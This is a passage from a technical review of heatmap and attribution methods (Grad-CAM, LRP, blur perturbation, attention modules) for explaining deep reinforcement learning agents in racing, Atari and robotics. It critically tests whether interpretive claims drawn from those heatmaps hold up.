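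On the straights at Monza, the heatmaps highlighted distant features such as the horizon and tree line, and in tight bends they highlighted the nearby curbs. Vasco and colleagues compare this with the gaze of human racing drivers, who also look far ahead on straights and at the inside of the bend when cornering.

The heatmaps were tested by blacking out pixels while the agent drove. The agent consistently finished laps with 10% of the pixels blacked out at random, and finished none with 20%. Its performance dropped significantly when the highlighted pixels, at most about 5% of the image, were blacked out. This is good evidence that the highlighted pixels matter more than random ones. But random black dots leave every object partly visible, while blacking out the highlighted pixels may erase a whole curb or the edge of the track. Blacking out the same number of pixels chosen by an edge detector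 would show how much of the effect depends on the heatmap's information about the network.

The heatmaps also highlighted the rear-view mirror, which is odd in a race without opponents. Vasco and colleagues suggest that the agent used it to work out where it was on the track. They trained new agents with the mirror blacked out, and these still beat the best human time. They conclude that the attention to the mirror was an artefact of training on a track that never changes. The experiment shows that an agent can drive this fast without the mirror, but the new agents are different networks, so the original agent may still have relied on it. Blacking out the mirror for the original agent would have tested this directly. The ROAR test has the same problem because it also involves retraining.

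Grad-CAM gives no score to the 17 numbers because they enter the network after the convolutional layers, but driving depends heavily on them. With 2% noise in these numbers, all agents finished their laps. With 4%, only a third did, and above 6% none could drive. The heatmap therefore shows only how steering depends on the image. Grad-CAM can't produce a heatmap for the critic here because Vasco and colleagues gave the critic exact information about the course instead of the image.

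### LRP on value networks

LRP needs little adaptation for an ordinary DQN. Relevance starts at the Q-value of one action and passes back through two fully connected and three convolutional layers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used LRP this way on Atari agents.

Huber, Schiller and André, in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted heatmaps for people without a background in machine learning. Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that they prefer a few selected causes to a complete list, and an ordinary LRP map marks everything that contributed. Their argmax rule therefore passes all of a neuron's relevance to the single input that contributed most:

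Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ if i has the largest contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ, and 0 otherwise

The argmax rule passes all of a neuron's relevance to the input that contributes most, as Bach and colleagues had already done for max-pooling layers. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and three inputs that contribute 3, 2.9 and 0.1. Both rules conserve the total, but the z-plus rule gives the inputs 3, 2.9 and 0.1, while the argmax rule gives them 6, 0 and 0.

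The drawback is that the second input receives no relevance, although it contributed almost as much as the first. If its contribution rises from 2.9 to 3.1, it receives all the relevance instead, so the heatmap can change abruptly between two nearly identical frames. Using the rule in every layer would also leave only a few bright pixels. Huber and colleagues therefore use it only between convolutional layers, and use the z-plus rule in the fully connected layers and at the input.

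The mixture also carries the risk that Sixt and colleagues identified, because neither rule assigns negative shares of relevance. Under the argmax rule, when relevance from two neurons reaches the same neuron below, it follows the same path from there. The heatmaps for two actions may therefore look alike even if the upper layers distinguish the actions clearly.

Many later DQN agents use a dueling network, which computes the state value S(s) and the advantages A(s, a) in separate branches and combines them:

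Q(s, a) = S(s) + A(s, a) − average of A over all actions

Huber and colleagues treat the advantage minus its average as the contribution of the advantage branch. They set negative contributions to zero and divide the Q-value between the two branches in proportion to what remains. In the example with two actions, the state value is 10.1 and the adjusted advantages are 0.1 for left and −0.1 for right:

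| Action explained | Relevance to the state value | Relevance to the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | 10.0 | 0 |

About 99% of the relevance for left goes to the state value, which is the same for every action. The heatmap for right contains nothing specific to that action. Huber and colleagues decided against explaining the branches separately because the relevance would no longer add up to the Q-value. In this example, keeping that sum makes the agent's choice harder to explain.

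Starting LRP from the advantage branch alone only partly solves the problem. If a feature raises both advantages equally, its effect cancels in the formula for Q, but it still gets relevance when LRP starts at A(s, left). Starting from the difference between the two advantages removes this relevance, provided that the propagation rule in the layers below lets the contributions from the two advantages cancel.

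The dueling rule can also reverse the sign of relevance when returns are negative, for example when an agent is losing at Pong. Suppose the state value is −5 and the adjusted advantage of the chosen action is 0.1, so Q is −4.9. The rule sets the state value's share to zero and passes the full −4.9 to the advantage branch. Evidence that favours the action then gets negative relevance. If both contributions are negative, the rule passes nothing on and the heatmap is blank.

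Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use LRP to produce a number for each object, such as the ball or the paddle, instead of a picture. They find the neurons in the last hidden layer that account for 90% of the relevance and run LRP from each one back to the input. They add up the relevance on each object, weight it by the relevance of the neuron it came from, and average over 50 situations. All objects must be visible in every situation and may not overlap.

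The result is a profile with one score per object. Because the situations stay the same, any change in the profile during training must come from the network's weights. The sums depend on an object's size as well as its importance, so Beylier and colleagues mainly compare the same objects across agents or stages of training. They also repeat their main results with other attribution methods.

The profile can also cover inputs other than images. Beylier and colleagues apply it to simulated users with muscles, who receive both vision and information about their posture, and compare the relevance of the two. *Improving explainability of deep RL in Robotics* describes related work by Taghian, Miwa and colleagues, who used LRP on robot controllers in 2024. LRP has an advantage over Grad-CAM for such agents because it can score every input, including numbers like the 17 that the racing agent receives.

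### Attention built into the agent

All the methods above explain an agent after training. Another approach is to give the network an attention module, which learns a weight for each position and multiplies the feature maps by it. The weights serve as the heatmap and require no extra computation when the agent runs.

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added separate modules to the actor and the critic. Each module produces a mask M with values between 0 and 1, which multiplies the features F, and the branch continues with the masked features F · M. The agent needs a memory, but an ordinary recurrent layer loses the layout of the image, so they used a convolutional recurrent layer. The actor has one mask for all actions, so unlike Grad-CAM, it can't show separately what supported each action,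 such as left or right. The mask also doesn't show whether the features at a position with a high mask value raised or lowered an action's probability.

To test whether the mask matters, they inverted it, replacing M with 1 − M in the trained actor. These are the average scores over 100 games for the version with both masks:

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
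| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

Itaya and colleagues conclude that the mask highlights regions useful for scoring, but their test of inverting the mask is weaker evidence than it appears. A mask that is 0.9 everywhere highlights nothing, yet inverting it would multiply every feature by 0.1 instead of 0.9. The network was never trained on features scaled that way, so the agent might fail just as badly. Shuffling the mask's values across positions would keep their sizes and test only their locations.

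Building attention into an agent also changes the agent, much as CAM requires a modified classifier. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for oxygen, the agent without attention masks averaged 2,728.2 points. The version with both masks averaged 6,701.9 and was the only one that learned to refill its oxygen. The masks improved the agent's play, but they explain a different agent from the one without them.

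In other cases, attention lowers the score. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) tested several designs on six games, with five training runs each. An earlier attention module reduced the average score in BeamRider from 6,949 to 583. Their own module, placed between the convolutional and fully connected layers, scored 6,634 in BeamRider and beat the standard network in the other five games by slight to considerable margins, though scores varied a lot. It added 8.9% more weights. A version with finer convolutional features gave sharper heatmaps but lower scores.

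Nikulin and colleagues also measured how closely the heatmaps matched the eye movements of human players. Like the pointing game, this tests whether a heatmap looks plausible to people, not whether it is faithful. Even in the module's own network, an attention weight applies to a feature computed from a whole patch of the image, and later layers may ignore that feature. A built-in heatmap shows exactly which weights the network applied, but researchers still need to test it like any other heatmap before they can say which objects determined the action.

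### Transformer and vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, usually with a transformer. The versions of LRP and gradient methods adapted to transformers also work here, including their special treatment of attention weights and normalisation. Many of these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so there may be no Q-value to explain. The quantity to explain is then the score of an action token or one component of a continuous movement, which has the same problem of signs as steering.

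When a robot is instructed to pick up the red cup, one can change "red" to "blue" and explain the difference between the two predicted movements. Whatever keeps the arm steady in both cases cancels out, as the display of lives did in the example with two Q-values. But a backward pass may estimate the effect of this change poorly, as attribution patching did for the robot model π0.5. Running the policy on both instructions takes only one more forward pass and measures the change in movement directly.

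## What have heatmaps shown about trained agents, and did the claims hold up?

Researchers have used heatmaps to claim that agents aim at particular targets, memorise their opponents and exploit loopholes in games. Most of these agents play Atari games, where such claims are unusually easy to test because researchers can move an object on the screen and let the agent keep playing. Few have done this, and the existing tests support some claims and contradict others.

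### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found plain gradient heatmaps of agents hard to read and developed a perturbation method instead. It blurs a small region of the current frame and measures how much the actor's output changes. Write I for the frame, A for a blurred copy of it, and M for a soft round mask centred on position (i, j), with values between 0 and 1. The altered frame is

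I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

and the heatmap's value at that position is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (hₐ(I) − hₐ(I′))²

where hₐ is the actor's score for action a before the softmax. The same formula with the predicted return gives a heatmap for the critic. A grey square would add edges that weren't in the picture, while a blur only makes the position of an object less certain. The frames have 80 by 80 pixels and the blur moves in steps of five, so one heatmap takes 256 forward passes on top of the original one.

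The formula squares the changes and sums them over all actions, so it loses their signs and counts changes that don't affect the choice. In the earlier example with two Q-values, hiding the display of lives lowers both by 5 and doesn't affect the choice, yet S is ½ · (25 + 25) = 25. For the coin, which determines the choice, S is only ½ · 0.3² = 0.045.

The agents also have a recurrent memory, and the method blurs only the newest frame. An object can therefore be dark in the heatmap because the agent's memory already holds its position from earlier frames.

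### A planted shortcut

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues built agents whose strategy they knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which encoded a strong expert agent's move, and trained new agents to predict that move. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints, so they had to look at the game. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above the human level in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The heatmaps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents that could use them.

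This is good evidence that the method can reveal a shortcut. But this test was easier than the usual problem, because the researchers knew where to look and a row of dots above the playing field is obviously not part of the game.

They then showed videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout to 31 students, first without heatmaps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

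| Answer | Video alone | Video with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The difference comes to seven students. Everyone watched the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched them twice, so a second look may explain part of the difference. But the students' comments suggest that the heatmaps had an effect. Students generally said they had changed their minds after seeing that one agent attended mainly to "the green dots". When asked what that agent mainly used to make its decisions, 67.7% said the ball before they saw the heatmaps, and 67.7% said the hint pixels afterwards.

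The students had to spot a cheating agent, and the chess players who solved more puzzles with SARFA's heatmaps were looking for the best move. Neither group had to predict what an agent would do next. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, cite recent work suggesting that simply showing users heatmaps may not be enough to explain an agent. They add that user studies can end up measuring how convincing a heatmap looks.

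### Strategies read from heatmaps

Greydanus and colleagues also used their heatmaps on agents whose strategies they didn't know. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From the videos, they thought the agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But while the ball approached, the heatmaps highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had memorised a series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent.

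The agent may well have done so, but the dark ball could also be explained by the agent's memory or by the blur, which leaves a smear centred on the ball's true position. One could test the claim by changing how the opponent moves and checking whether the agent still wins.

The heatmap highlighted the ball after the winning shot, but not when the agent had to hit it. Greydanus and colleagues say the highlighting after the shot makes sense because neither paddle can affect the outcome any more. But at that point the agent has no use for the ball's position either. Their account is meant to explain both observations, and it is hard to think of a heatmap that would have contradicted it.

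In Breakout, a strong player digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The critic's heatmap was fairly inactive at first, then lit up at the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stayed bright there for the next 70. The researchers inferred that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode". In Space Invaders, they took the actor's heatmap as evidence that the agent aims at individual aliens instead of firing indiscriminately at dense groups.

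The heatmaps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared and ignore the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to look at the rewards, and they noticed that an agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it. One can check this without a heatmap, but the heatmaps don't prove that it caused the agents to ignore the ghosts.

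In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Sebastian Lapuschkin and his co-authors describe a similar case, using LRP on an agent that played Atari Pinball. After long training, the agent's heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers. They found the explanation in the recorded games, where the agent moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept it passing back and forth over a switch indefinitely. It did this only by nudging the table, gently enough to avoid the game's tilt penalty. On a real pinball machine, a few strong nudges would end the turn.

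The researchers used the heatmap to choose which games to watch, but the trick is visible in the recorded games, so that finding doesn't depend on the heatmap. Their narrower claim, that the network ignores the flippers throughout the game, does depend on it. They could have tested that claim by erasing the flippers from the screen.

The same paper includes such a test for an image classifier. LRP showed that the classifier recognised horses largely by a source tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag weakened the classification considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the output from "car" to "horse".

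### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used heatmaps of agents. They searched 90 papers that cited work on one of four kinds of heatmap and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 claims assumed that bright regions showed what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with a further experiment.

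In all three cases, the experiment agreed with the claim:

- Heatmaps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. Researchers placed an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent passed it by.
- A Space Invaders agent seemed to have a fixed habit of shooting from the far left. When researchers turned the aliens' formation upside down, it did the same thing and failed.
- A Seaquest agent appeared not to understand that its submarine must surface for oxygen. Researchers let it play several games, and suffocation turned out to be its main cause of death.

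The sample is too small, and too likely to leave out failed tests, to suggest that the other 43 claims are also true. But these tests can be simple, since the first needed only one additional pellet.

Some of the claims are worded so that no experiment could test them. One paper says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Another describes a racing agent whose heatmap moved from the cars to the countdown display when only 13 cars remained to overtake, and says that the agent "celebrates in advance". Atrey and colleagues object that claims using words like "misunderstood" don't specify any observation that would show them to be false. One could instead predict, for example, that the agent will shoot just as often if an enemy replaces the diver. That prediction would be wrong if the agent then shot much more often.

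People also add their own assumptions when they infer a strategy from a heatmap. They divide a game into objects such as a ball, a paddle and a tunnel, and purposes such as aiming and avoiding, and readily assume that the network does the same. A bright patch on a gap in the wall could mean that the agent is aiming at the gap, or only that it responds to that part of the screen.

Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend putting every claim into the same form:

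{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

A researcher who fills in the three blanks has to say what the agent has learned and what it should do as a result, and either claim can turn out to be wrong.

### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three such claims with Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. After an edit such as moving a brick, the game draws a normal picture of the new situation, whereas a blur or a grey square produces pictures that the game never shows. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made heatmaps with plain gradients, Greydanus and colleagues' blur, and a method that masks whole objects.

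The Breakout claim was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the bright patch on the tunnel should move with it. Shifting the bricks to the left made the patch fade, and shifting them to the right made it stronger. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the screen.

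This contradicts the interpretation of the heatmap, but it isn't evidence that the heatmap is unfaithful. An agent might have learned to aim at gaps in only one part of the wall, and a faithful heatmap should then fade when the gap moves elsewhere. The experiment measured how brightly the heatmap marked the tunnel, not where the agent sent the ball, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have aimed at the new gap.

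In heatmaps for Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's figure. The agent may have used the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways without changing the rewards: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's total reward changed in all four versions, usually because the agent died early, and it clearly fell with the resets and the random numbers. But the display stayed about as bright in every version.

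So the heatmap was right that the agent depends on the score display. It didn't show how the agent uses the display or which changes to it would do harm. Atrey and colleagues compared the change in reward with the change in brightness and found correlations of only 0.041 to 0.274 for the object method. (They call these insignificant for all but one of the four changes. By the p-values in their appendix, it is the other way round, and all but one are significant. They are still weak, since a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.)

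The last claim was that enemies near the player are brighter because the agent has learned to watch for them. Atrey and colleagues measured the brightness and distance of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved enemies closer or further away and measured again. They report no correlation in either case. However, their appendix shows that with the blur method, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer in normal play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was significant.

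Nearby enemies were therefore brighter in these heatmaps, as they had seemed to be, but mostly not because of their distance. An enemy may tend to come close in situations that also differ in other ways, such as at a junction where the agent has to choose a path. Watching more games would only have seemed to confirm that distance was the cause.

### Randomisation and insertion tests on agents

Atrey and colleagues tested people's interpretations of heatmaps. To test the heatmaps themselves, Huber and colleagues compared five methods of producing them: occlusion, RISE, LIME, SARFA and Greydanus and colleagues' blur. They used DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, with 1,000 situations from each game.

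When Huber and colleagues randomised the networks from the output layer down, most of the heatmaps changed as they should. The exception was the blur method, whose heatmaps changed little when the output layer became random. To find out why, the researchers modified one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the change in all outputs, made the heatmaps depend much more strongly on the output layer.

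The formula explains why. Let Δ be the change that the blur causes in the last hidden layer. The output layer multiplies Δ by a matrix W, and the heatmap shows ½‖WΔ‖². If W consists of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s², and there are n actions, then on average

½‖WΔ‖² = ½ · n · s² · ‖Δ‖²

The heatmap for a random output layer therefore looks roughly like a map of ‖Δ‖², which measures how strongly each region affects the last hidden layer. If the trained agent's heatmap looks much the same, it shows little about how the output layer turns that layer's values into a choice. This weakens the claims about Pong and Space Invaders, which are about why the agent chose its moves.

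LIME's heatmaps also stayed similar on the HOG measure, probably because of the fixed borders between its groups of pixels, as with image classifiers.

They then ran an insertion test, uncovering 84 pixels at a time in the order of the heatmap. They measured the Q-value and the advantage separately, and hid the pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average results for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

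| Heatmap | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random heatmap | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

When pixels were covered with black, occlusion was best for the Q-value and SARFA was best for the advantage, which SARFA was designed to isolate. When they were covered with noise, both did worse than a random heatmap, which beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

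The two methods lost because they also used black to hide pixels. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey, its Q-value result with noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98. Giving SARFA a noise perturbation raised its advantage result with noise from −0.74 to 1.12. But both methods' results with black then fell to about the level of a random heatmap. Picard and colleagues found the same dependence on the reference input for image classifiers. Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that suit both kinds of test, and none did well throughout.

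A heatmap can also score high without being faithful. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by its value for the complete screen, so a score of 3.08 suggests that the Q-values for partly hidden screens were about three times as high as for the complete one. Hidden ghosts could explain this. A heatmap can thus score high when the threats are uncovered last, even if the agent would choose a different action without them.

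### Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation on agents

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared gradient-based heatmaps by eye on agents trained to play Breakout and Seaquest. Guided Backpropagation gave the steadiest heatmaps and marked the most objects, including the oxygen bar in Seaquest, which Grad-CAM missed.

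For one actor in Breakout, the Grad-CAM map was inverted, with the ball and the paddle dark and their surroundings bright. The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM could produce this. Suppose one feature map is 4 at the ball and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of −0.5, and another is 1 everywhere, with a weight of 0.3. The weighted sum is −1.7 at the ball and 0.3 everywhere else. The ReLU sets the ball to 0, and rescaling sets the background to 1. The ball affects the action more than anything else on the screen, but the heatmap shows it as the only irrelevant spot. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map, which would remove the ball, and Rosynski and colleagues found that combination unreliable.

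They also expected Grad-CAM to highlight the particular fish that an agent was about to shoot or avoid, but saw no connection between the heatmap and the chosen action. They suspect that Grad-CAM's averaging hides the difference. Their choice of layer may also matter, since they mostly used the first convolutional layer, whose features are the least specific to one action. They chose it because its maps looked best, while later layers gave maps that were blurrier and more often inverted.

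Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the warnings of Adebayo and colleagues about Guided Backpropagation don't apply to agents. But they didn't randomise any weights, so they didn't repeat the test behind those warnings. They observed that the heatmaps of well-trained and badly trained agents look different, as Yona and Greenfeld also found for classifiers. This difference doesn't rule out that the heatmaps depend only weakly on the upper layers.

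Their most practical suggestion is to use the heatmap as an early sign that a network is learning. A modified Grad-CAM highlighted fish and the submarine after 325 episodes, when 75% of the agent's actions were still random, while the rewards showed no progress until about episode 1,500. The same gap affects this suggestion, because a network with random weights may highlight the objects too, as with handwritten digits. Comparing the heatmap with one from an untrained copy would show whether the network had learned anything.

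Their best evidence comes from debugging. An agent that scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest had strong but chaotic gradients in the branch that computes the state value. They searched that branch and found two programming errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging it with the network's other branch. The errors existed whether or not the heatmap was faithful, so this claim needs no further test. The score alone wouldn't have revealed them, because a comparable network scored about the same.

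### Following heatmaps through training

A heatmap of one frame invites a story about that frame. Averages over many frames and many agents leave less room for stories, and one can compare them between stages of training. Lapuschkin and his co-authors did this for Breakout with a measure of relative relevance:

relative relevance = (mean relevance of the object's pixels) / (mean relevance of all pixels)

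Over six training runs, the network's relevance was at first mainly on the ball, then increased on the paddle, and finally on the corners where the agent digs its tunnels. This order fits how the agent's play improves, but the paper reports no experiment that removes or moves these objects at each stage.

Beylier and colleagues' profiles add up the relevance on each object instead of averaging it over the pixels, which can reverse the objects' ranking. Suppose that on a screen of 7,056 pixels, a ball of 4 pixels gets 2% of the relevance and 1,000 pixels of bricks get 60%. The bricks' total is 30 times the ball's. But the relative relevance, which is an object's average per pixel divided by the screen's average, is about 35 for the ball and 4 for the bricks. Two studies of the same agent could therefore report opposite rankings.

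Researchers have also compared heatmaps with human eye movements. According to Beylier and colleagues, a 2021 study by Suna Sihang Guo and others found that the heatmaps of Atari agents gradually became more like the gaze of human players during training, and that this went along with better scores. Similarity and scores both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. An agent could also play well while relying on things people never look at, as the Pinball agent's trick suggests.

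A more direct check is to derive a prediction from the heatmaps and test it on the agent's behaviour. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. One was ordinary Pong, one added a second ball that earned nothing, and one added a second ball that also earned points. They then sent both balls towards the agent at once, too far apart for it to reach both, and recorded which one it went for across 100 trials.

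Agents generally preferred the ball that had more relevance. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because the rewards shape both the heatmaps and the behaviour. The result for the worthless ball is more informative. The ball still had some relevance in the heatmaps, and agents sometimes went for it, although from the rewards alone, we would expect them to learn to ignore it. In a later version of the experiment, swapping the balls' colours didn't change the preferences, so the agents weren't just following a colour.

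The 2025 study by Beylier and colleagues extends this to DQN, its variant QR-DQN, and two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, on four Atari games, with ten agents for each algorithm. In Breakout, all four algorithms first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before the agents' scores had improved much. DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of the relevance on the bricks, and A2C and PPO with about 20%, even though QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO.

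If these profiles are right, changing the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN more. Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour without any retraining and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward

Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, which means they lost almost all their points, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. As a control, the researchers changed a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, and none of the agents did noticeably worse.

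This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap with an untested interpretation. The heatmaps led to a prediction that could have failed, the test used the original agents, and the control rules out a general sensitivity to changed colours. The profiles also looked similar with three other attribution methods.

The test compares only four algorithms, which fall into two groups, so some other difference between the groups could explain both the heatmaps and the failures. Checking whether individual DQN agents with more relevance on the bricks lost more points would help to rule this out. The profiles also don't predict the size of the effect, because A2C and PPO had about 20% of their relevance on the bricks and lost almost no points.

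The target score may also account for part of the difference. Beylier and colleagues start LRP from the network's whole output, and DQN's Q-values depend on how many points the agent can still earn from the remaining bricks, as well as on which move is best. Two agents that choose their moves in the same way could therefore have different profiles. But this can't explain why recolouring the bricks ruined the play of only one group.

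In another task, Beylier and colleagues' simulated users had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. The agents relied more on their sense of posture than on vision. The researchers suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved by up to 10 cm. In the new agents' heatmaps, the buttons had significantly more relevance.

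The result fits the suspicion, but the evidence is weaker than in Breakout because it comes from retrained agents, as it did in the test of the racing agent's mirror. The new agents also hardly learned the task, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the original ones. Moving the buttons while the original agents played would have matched the Breakout test more closely.
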